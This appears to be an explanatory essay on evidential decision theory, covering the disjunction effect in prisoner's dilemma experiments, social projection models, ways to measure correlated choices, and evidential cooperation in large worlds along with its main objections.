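The players' choices may be linked only in the way that tosses of a coin of unknown bias are. Suppose 60% of players in a large group cooperate, and an experimenter pairs them at random. Cooperators and defectors will both meet a cooperator about 60% of the time. A player who doesn't know this figure can still reasonably treat their own choice as evidence of what their opponent will do. Dawes's argument supports this inference, but it does not show that the opponent would have chosen differently if the player had.

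The argument also assumes that you are typical of the group, which you may not be if you cooperate because you have just read about Dawes.

American election surveys suggest that people consider other evidence but often still give their own preferences too much weight. In 1980, 87% of Jimmy Carter's voters expected him to win, while 80% of Ronald Reagan's voters expected Reagan to win. Both sides could read the same polls, and each voter's own preference, a single extra observation, could hardly justify such different forecasts. Wishful thinking may explain part of the gap. In 1984, only 29% of Walter Mondale's voters expected him to beat Reagan, so most of them did not assume that the country agreed with them. These surveys also concern preferences between candidates, and someone can expect others to share their preference without thinking that their own decision to vote makes any difference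 to what others do.

### When players know the other's move

If people cooperate because they take their own choice as evidence about the other player's, they should stop once they know what the other player did. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that players faced only once with each opponent. Players defected in 97% of games when they knew the other had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they did not know the other's choice.

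This pattern conflicts with Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which says that if you would choose an act whichever of two things turned out to be true, you should also choose it when you don't know which is true. The dominance argument for defecting has the same form. Kindness doesn't easily explain the results. A kind player would presumably be more generous towards someone who had already cooperated, but players cooperated in 16% of the games in which they knew the other had cooperated and in 37% of the games in which they didn't know the other's move.

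Shafir and Tversky suggested that the players were engaging in "quasi-magical thinking". Before knowing the opponent's move, a player may feel that a like-minded opponent will reach the same decision, and so compare joint cooperation with joint defection. Once the player knows the move, only one of these outcomes is still possible, and defecting pays more. An evidential reasoner could behave the same way without any magical thinking.

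*A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* (Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang, 2006) reports that the players were actually facing a computer. Some may have believed that another person would decide as they did, but no other person's choice could have depended on theirs.

Later experiments changed several features of the original. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, had people play against each other and asked them to predict the other player's choice instead of telling them what it was. Li and Taplin, like Shafir and Tversky, used a computer opponent that players took for a person. Busemeyer and colleagues also used a computer but told the players so. The table gives the percentage of games in which players defected.

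| Experiment | Other known or expected to defect | Other known or expected to cooperate | Other's move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97 | 84 | 63 |
| Croson | 67 | 32 | 30 |
| Li and Taplin | 83 | 66 | 60 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 91 | 84 | 66 |

In every row, players defected least when they didn't know the other's move, but in Croson's experiment the difference between the last two columns is tiny. Her players were much more likely to cooperate if they expected cooperation. They may have based their expectations on their own inclinations or wanted to reciprocate the cooperation they expected, and the percentages fit either explanation.

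Busemeyer and colleagues ran their own experiment with 88 students at Indiana University. Each student saw six sets of payoffs three times, once with the computer's move unknown and once with each possible move known. The unknown version of each set always came first, so the students may have defected more in the other versions partly because they had more experience by then.

In one example of the kind of game they used, each player gets 20 points if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 25 and the cooperator gets 5. Under the evidential formula, cooperating is better with these payoffs if p − q is greater than 1/3. Dawes's argument implies a difference of exactly 1/3 for someone who has never seen anyone else play, so an evidential reasoner in that position would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

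The students knew that their opponent was a computer, which makes it less likely that they cooperated because they thought it was like-minded. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that people may attribute similar thinking even to computers. But in another experiment, Acevedo and Krueger found evidence that people reason from their own choice when they play against people but not against something else.

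Uncertainty might also make people cooperate for reasons unrelated to their similarity to the other player. If two-thirds of players chose at random when they didn't know the other's move, and the rest defected 90% of the time, about 63% of choices would be defections, the same rate as in Shafir and Tversky's experiment.

Busemeyer and colleagues doubt that guessing is the whole explanation, because a similar pattern appears in a gambling experiment. People could repeat a bet that gave them an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. 69% chose to play again after learning that they had won the first bet, and 59% did after learning that they had lost. Only 36% did when they didn't know the result, well below the 50% that random guessing would produce. Since the gamble has no second player, reasoning from one's own choice to another person's can't explain this result. The same cause might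 also affect choices in the prisoner's dilemma.

Busemeyer and colleagues offer an explanation that uses mathematics from quantum theory. In their model, incompatible beliefs can interfere with each other while a person is undecided. It uses four adjustable numbers to fit three percentages, and they acknowledge that they don't have enough data to test it rigorously.

### A model of evidential reasoning in games

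A model from economics represents this kind of reasoning with a *social projection function*, which takes a player's own strategy and returns what she believes the others will do. A causal reasoner's function is constant, because she expects the same behaviour from others whichever strategy she considers. If she reasons evidentially, the function can vary with her strategy. In the simplest version, the identity function, she expects others to do exactly what she does.

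Take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 8 for joint cooperation, 4 for joint defection, 10 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. If you cooperate with probability x and the other player with probability y, your expected payoff is:

4 − 4x + 6y + 2xy

If y is fixed, the payoff falls as x rises, so a causal reasoner defects. Under the identity function, y equals x, so the payoff is 4 + 2x + 2x². This rises from 4 at x = 0 to 8 at x = 1, so an evidential reasoner with these beliefs cooperates.

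Players are in an *evidential equilibrium* if each does what is best according to their own projection function. Their beliefs need not be true and, unlike in Spohn's dependency equilibrium, need not agree with each other.

Suppose that Ann uses the identity function, meaning she expects Bob to make the same choice she does, while Bob reasons causally. Ann cooperates and gets nothing, while Bob defects and gets 10. This is an evidential equilibrium even though Ann's expectation was wrong. A *consistent* evidential equilibrium also requires the players' beliefs about each other to be correct, which rules this case out. But even in a consistent equilibrium, neither player's choice has to depend on the other's. Two players who both use the identity function will cooperate and be right about each other, although one might still have cooperated if the other had defected.

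The researchers who proposed the model regard evidential reasoning as a useful rule of thumb but not a valid form of inference because, they say, it violates the sure-thing principle. But Dawes's argument shows that an inference from your own choice to other people's can be valid. The sure-thing principle applies only to the further step of treating that inference as a reason to act.

The model can also fit too many results. Suppose two people each demand a share of a cake and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. Every division of the cake between them is a consistent evidential equilibrium under some pair of projection functions. To test the model, researchers therefore need to measure people's beliefs separately from their choices.

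One way to look for an effect of such beliefs is to make players more confident that they are alike. The economists Simon Gächter and Christian Thöni had people contribute to a shared fund and then grouped them by how much they had given. When the most generous contributors played with one another, they gave much more over the next ten rounds and sometimes came close to the best result for the group. This fits the idea that people cooperate more when they expect to meet others like themselves. But generous people might give more in any group, and after the first round they could respond to what the others had done.

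### Measuring dependence

The choices of two copies of a computer program are linked much more strongly than those of two people, but training can still teach the copies to ignore that link. In 2026, researchers trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. They scored each attempt by how well it did against other attempts at the same problem and rewarded those that scored above the group's average. In any mixed group, attempts that defected did better than attempts that cooperated, so the model learned to defect. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. Of its answers to 130 questions about such problems, 24 moved from favouring only EDT to favouring only CDT, and two moved the other way.

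To test for a link between two people's choices, an experimenter would have to record both choices. She could recruit pairs who are alike in some way, such as identical twins or strangers who gave similar answers to a questionnaire, and have each person play one prisoner's dilemma without contact with the other. She could then estimate p − q by comparing the cooperation rates among the partners of cooperators and the partners of defectors. In pairs formed at random from the same people, the difference should be close to zero, so a clearly larger difference in the matched pairs would come from what the partners have in common.

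She could also test whether a new reason breaks the link. In half the matched pairs, chosen at random, she would give only one person the argument from likeness. If p − q were smaller in those pairs, the argument would probably have displaced reasons that the partners shared. If p − q stayed the same, people might be able to act on the argument and keep their link to those who have never heard it.

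A weak link would be hard to detect. If about half the players cooperate, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. An experimenter would need about 39,000 pairs for a true difference of 1/99 to be twice the standard error.

None of the experiments on voting or the prisoner's dilemma described above used this design. Studies of twins in economic games come closer because they compare both twins' choices, but they are usually designed to separate the effects of genes and upbringing. They don't give one twin a new reason for choosing and then check whether the twins' choices are still correlated.

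Even this design would measure only a correlation, which can't show what Bob would have done if Ann had chosen differently. Making Ann cooperate or defect on the toss of a coin wouldn't help, because the coin would replace whatever reasons she shares with Bob. Causal and logical decision theorists would both predict that Bob's choice won't vary with the coin, since he can't see it. If a correlation remained in the pairs where only Ann had read the argument, a logical decision theorist might conclude that she and Bob still shared a step in their reasoning that decided their choices, while a causal decision theorist could attribute the correlation to Ann and Bob's similar upbringing.

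## Cooperation with distant strangers in a very large universe

A conditional difference of 1/99 between two people's choices is hard to detect and usually too small to affect what either should do. It could matter a great deal if it held between one person and billions of others. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that we are probably in that position. The universe may extend far beyond what we can observe or reach and contain a vast number of intelligent agents. Some of them presumably make decisions much as we do but have quite different values. If you help bring about what they value when doing so requires little sacrifice, that is evidence that they do the same for what you value. Researchers now call this idea *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, or ECL.

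In one of Oesterheld's examples, a person who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little suffering left. She could reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or found a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents who value such things. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art lives in a world with plenty of art and a lot of suffering, which she could easily relieve. Neither can reward the other or even learn that the other exists. But if they reason alike, the first agent's choice to found the society is evidence that the second chooses to relieve suffering.

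Distance helps the argument for cooperation because nobody can get reliable news about what people beyond the observable universe will do. Oesterheld thinks this kind of cooperation has few uses on Earth, where we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices. He imagines a player in a game like Hofstadter's who is about to post a card with her decision to cooperate. A postal worker whose predictions are almost always right tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect, so her own choice is now almost no evidence about theirs.

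### Adding up many weak links

In Oesterheld's version of the game, each of twenty players either gives every other player $2 or takes $5. If the conditional difference, p − q, is the same for each of the other players, cooperating is worth 19 × (p − q) × $2 and costs $5. Under the evidential formula, cooperating is therefore better when p − q is above about 0.13. With a thousand other players, the threshold would be only 0.0025, because the gain from defecting is $5 however many players there are. In Hofstadter's own experiment, each additional player also increased the gain from defecting, so having more players didn't lower the threshold.

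More generally, you should help if:

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × bᵢ > c

Here i indexes the other agents, and pᵢ − qᵢ is the conditional difference for agent i. Agent i's help is worth bᵢ to you, and you lose c by helping.

Suppose there are 10,000 other agents, each conditional difference is 0.01, each agent's help is worth 0.05 to you, and you lose 1 by helping. The sum is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5, so you should help. But if only one agent in a hundred has the reason you are acting on, and your choice is no evidence about the rest, the sum falls to 0.05 and you shouldn't. Helping would then be worthwhile only if there were more than 200,000 other agents in total.

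Oesterheld agrees that only agents who share your reason for acting count. He argues that if you act purely for some reason, your act is no evidence about what people who don't know or care about that reason will do. The same applies to superrationality, so trying to cooperate in this way with nineteen people who make fun of the idea would be "rather fruitless". Your cooperating is therefore no evidence that causal reasoners will cooperate, but he thinks there may be enough agents without them. Suppose that 99.99% of agents are uncorrelated with you, which still leaves a billion who are correlated. If your cooperating makes each of these one percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million more cooperators. The number of acausal reasoners has to be large enough, given how strongly their choices correlate with yours, but they don't have to make up any particular share of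 all agents.

He allows one partial exception for causal reasoners. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into branches, so a person today will have many successors who can never meet. If, before a split, a causal reasoner commits to cooperating, she causes all of these successors to cooperate. Her commitment has no effect on civilisations that already exist elsewhere, so CDT gives her no reason to cooperate with them.

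A larger universe also helps only if each distant agent's help is still worth as much to you as the number of agents grows. In a simplified calculation, Oesterheld supposes that n agents with unrelated goals always make the same choice. Each can produce b₁ units of value for itself or b₂ units for each of k agents picked at random. If they all help, you can expect n × (k/n) × b₂ = k × b₂ units of value, so the number of agents cancels out. If the link between your choice and theirs were weak, adding more agents of this kind would not make up for it, because each would be less likely to pick you.

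The sum can grow with the size of the universe if many agents share your values and you want them fulfilled everywhere. For example, a distant agent who reduces suffering benefits someone who wants less suffering wherever it occurs, but not someone who only wants a bigger house.

### Whom to help

People usually cooperate with those who can repay them. In Oesterheld's *donation ladder*, players stand in a long line without knowing their places, and each can either give the next player $5 or take $2. Nobody can repay the player behind them. But if players are sure to choose alike, giving is evidence of receiving $5, so they should all give. If they are less alike, giving is still better when p − q is above 0.4, where p is the probability that the player behind you gives if you give, and q is the probability that they give if you take. Oesterheld concludes that you may have reason to help agents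 who could never help you, because helping them is evidence that others, whom you cannot help, will help you.

Cooperation can break down if the players learn their places in line. The first player has nobody behind her, so she keeps the money. The second works this out and keeps his, and so on along the line. Oesterheld thinks they would still cooperate if they followed the policy they would have chosen before learning their places.

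He thinks cooperators can safely exclude one group, agents who don't cooperate superrationally. Every cooperator knows that this rule won't exclude her, so she loses nothing if the others adopt it too. Narrower rules are risky. If a player called Dennis decides that everyone should cooperate except people called Dennis, he should expect Dana to make the same exception for herself.

In practice, it may be impossible to keep help from reaching causal reasoners. Oesterheld isn't troubled by these free riders, because whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on how many agents are correlated with you, not on how many defect. This is right if the free riders want much the same things as the cooperators, since promoting their values then promotes the cooperators' values too. But if a fixed amount of help goes partly to goals that no cooperator has, that part is wasted.

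The cooperators must also decide how much weight to give one another's values. Oesterheld argues that they should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their values, because anyone who favours their own passes up some gains from trade. But the weights are hard to choose when the cooperators differ in their values and abilities. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* treats this choice as a bargaining problem in which the cooperators are unsure of one another's values.

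### Answers to common objections

In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) respond to an objection they often hear, that the argument requires EDT. They answer that any decision theory will do if it recommends cooperating with a near-copy and extends this to less similar agents.

Nguyen and Aldred also describe the "evidentialist's wager" of MacAskill and colleagues, an argument for people who are unsure which decision theory is right. If EDT is true, your choice is evidence about the choices of a great many others, so the stakes are much higher than if CDT is true. Even someone who thinks EDT is unlikely might therefore do best to follow it. Nguyen and Aldred are uncomfortable with this argument when a person is almost certain of CDT, but they don't think anyone should be that certain.

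Some critics compare ECL to *Pascal's mugging*, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else. Nguyen and Aldred reply that many small chances can add up to near certainty. Suppose you have a 0.1% chance of making a difference to each of a million agents. If the chances are independent, you will almost certainly make a difference to about a thousand of them. If they all depend on a single fact, such as whether acausal influence exists at all, you have a 99.9% chance of making no difference to anyone. The expected number is a thousand in both cases, but the comparison with Pascal's mugging is fair only in the second.

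Others worry that acausal influence might have harmful effects that nobody can foresee. Nguyen and Aldred answer that if such effects exist, people who ignore ECL have them too. They give a similar answer about infinite universes. If you have infinitely many copies, by ordinary arithmetic they gain the same infinite total whether each gains $1 or $10. Nguyen and Aldred regard this as a problem for everyone's ethics and note that several proposed ways of comparing infinite values would rank the $10 higher.

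Oesterheld considers whether some agents might tend to do the opposite of what you do, so that they are less likely to cooperate if you cooperate. He finds this implausible, because learning that one agent cooperates should normally raise your estimate of how many others do. There is also a limit to how negative the average correlation between agents in a large group can be. For example, if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

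A more serious objection is that real agents don't all have an option labelled "cooperate". A human and a distant civilisation may have no options in common, so it is unclear which of their acts should be correlated. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that both could make the same general commitment to do their best from now on for the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. They think agents in very different circumstances face this choice in much the same form. They also mention unpublished work arguing that differences between agents' options make ECL irrelevant.

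A commenter doubted that such a commitment would be enough. When an opportunity to help comes, the person still has to decide whether to take it. That decision may be correlated only with the decisions of agents facing a similar opportunity, so it may not be evidence about the agents who made the general commitment. Ruth's vote raises the same problem, because how many people it is evidence about depends on the reason that actually decides it.

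If the objections fail, ECL could matter a great deal. Nguyen and Aldred report Oesterheld's estimate that acting on ECL benefits his values as much as multiplying his resources by 1.5 to 5. They say that Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* mainly recommends trying to ensure that powerful AI systems cooperate in this way.

### Links with agents who share your values

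If your choice is evidence about agents who share your values, cooperating has a further cost. When they cooperate too, they spend less on what you all want. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL that Nguyen and Aldred's answers accompany, illustrates this with a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values, including you. Each can take $1 for their own values or divide $3 equally among all million agents. The conditional difference is 0.002 for agents who share your values and 0.001 for the others. The expected money for your values from each source is:

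| Source | You take the $1 | You share the $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Your own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Other agents with your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with different values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | About $21 | About $30 |

Cooperating is better, even though your link with each agent who shares your values is twice as strong as your link with each of the others. But if the conditional difference for the other agents were below about 0.0007, taking the $1 would be better. So with these payoffs, cooperating is worse if your links with like-minded agents are more than about three times as strong as your links with the others.

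Weakening both links equally makes little difference at first. But if both were a hundred times weaker, taking the $1 would be worth $1.20 and sharing only $0.33, because your own dollar would then outweigh nearly everything else. A larger population could offset the weakening but would not change the ratio between the two links, which the introduction calls "highly contested".

*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, ECL may give people no reason to change what they do. DiGiovanni applies his doubts to humans and early AI systems, and thinks they probably hold for advanced superintelligences too. He later commented that his case "basically holds up", though he considered other questions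 more important.

Jim Buhler reached a similar conclusion in an essay he wrote in 2023 and published later, with a warning that it might not reflect his current views. He accepts ECL in theory but says it should change a person's priorities only if she is linked with agents who have different values, can find out what those values are and how common each is, and knows a way to serve them better than pursuing her own goals would. He focuses on the second condition, which he thinks people don't meet.

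His reason is that the agents you are linked with are not a representative sample. When two agents decide alike, he argues, it is most likely because they share genes, experiences or design, which also shape their values. In his example, a woman who has just had lunch seems far more likely to be linked with herself before lunch than with a random cooperator elsewhere in the universe. Even that link is fragile, since whether an argument convinces her may depend on her mood or on who presents it. The agents linked with her will therefore either share her values or have values she can't predict, and in both cases he thinks she should pursue her own goals.

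Oesterheld responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that an agent's way of making decisions doesn't determine its goals, so two agents could both follow EDT and want entirely different things. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* adds that reasoning may converge, because successful agents tend to reason in similarly effective ways. The introduction suggests that some acts would help many kinds of agent, even if we don't know their values. For example, agents who think about ECL probably prefer more resources to fewer.

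Buhler's lunch example compares two individuals, but the calculation depends on whole groups. In the table, agents with different values contribute most of the gain because there are 99 times as many of them. Fragility also weakens links with like-minded agents, so fragility alone doesn't determine the ratio. But large numbers help only if the links with strangers are not vanishingly weak by comparison, and nobody has measured those links.

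### Whether correlations have a right answer

These correlations may be impossible to measure, even in principle. One writer on acausal trade argues that estimates of correlation are partly subjective, because p and q describe what to expect after two different acts and an agent performs only one. For example, two programs might know each other's code but be unable to work out everything it will do. The first rejects a cooperative policy because it predicts that the second would respond badly. The second would in fact have responded well, but the first never finds out because it never tries the policy. Two agents could therefore agree about everything they can check and still disagree about p − q.

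The writer thinks this problem may not be severe. Agents that are good at predicting other things may develop similar ways of estimating correlations, and the writer puts the chance that superintelligences would fail to coordinate for this reason at only 20%, assuming that coordination is their sole aim. Agents could also test their estimates by occasionally trying an act they expect to be worse, though this might disrupt cooperation that was already working. Humans can't run this test on agents they will never observe, so the doubt is harder for them to resolve.

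### When to look for evidence

Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that evidential reasoners will usually seek evidence about their correlations with other agents if getting it takes few resources and it could change whether cooperation looks worthwhile. They will avoid evidence that would predictably destroy the correlation, such as news of what the other agent chose.

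He also shows that the direction of influence matters. Alice, Bob and Carol are evidential reasoners, and each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice changes the probability of Bob's corresponding choice by 0.5, Bob's does the same for Carol's, and Carol's for Alice's. None of them has any influence in the other direction. This could happen if each had already seen evidence of what one of the others did.

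If Alice sends money to Bob, whom she can influence, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, whom he can influence, so Alice would gain nothing. If Alice instead sends it to Carol, who can influence her, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice, who can influence him. She then expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Finnveden concludes that evidential reasoners should help agents who think they can influence them. Evidential reasoners probably have no acausal reason to help an agent who thinks she lacks this influence, such as a causal reasoner.

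Now suppose that each link is equally likely to be perfect or absent, and that anyone can pay $0.10 to find out about one of them. Alice's expected gain depends on which link she checks, given that her policy is evidence of Bob's when her link with him exists:

| Alice's policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Send money to Carol without checking | $0.50 |
| Send it only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.15 |
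| Send it only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.90 |

Under the second policy, Bob also pays only if he can influence Carol, so he often keeps his money even when Alice's choice is linked with his. Under the third, he pays whenever Alice can influence him. Alice therefore does better by checking whether Carol can influence her than by checking whether she can influence Bob.

Finnveden's results assume that the agents don't predict one another and that their choices are correlated only because they may be following similar algorithms. The example also assumes that they can commit to a full policy before they learn anything, and that there is a fact about each link for them to discover. If estimates of correlation are partly subjective, Alice and Bob might examine the same evidence and still disagree about whether she can influence him.
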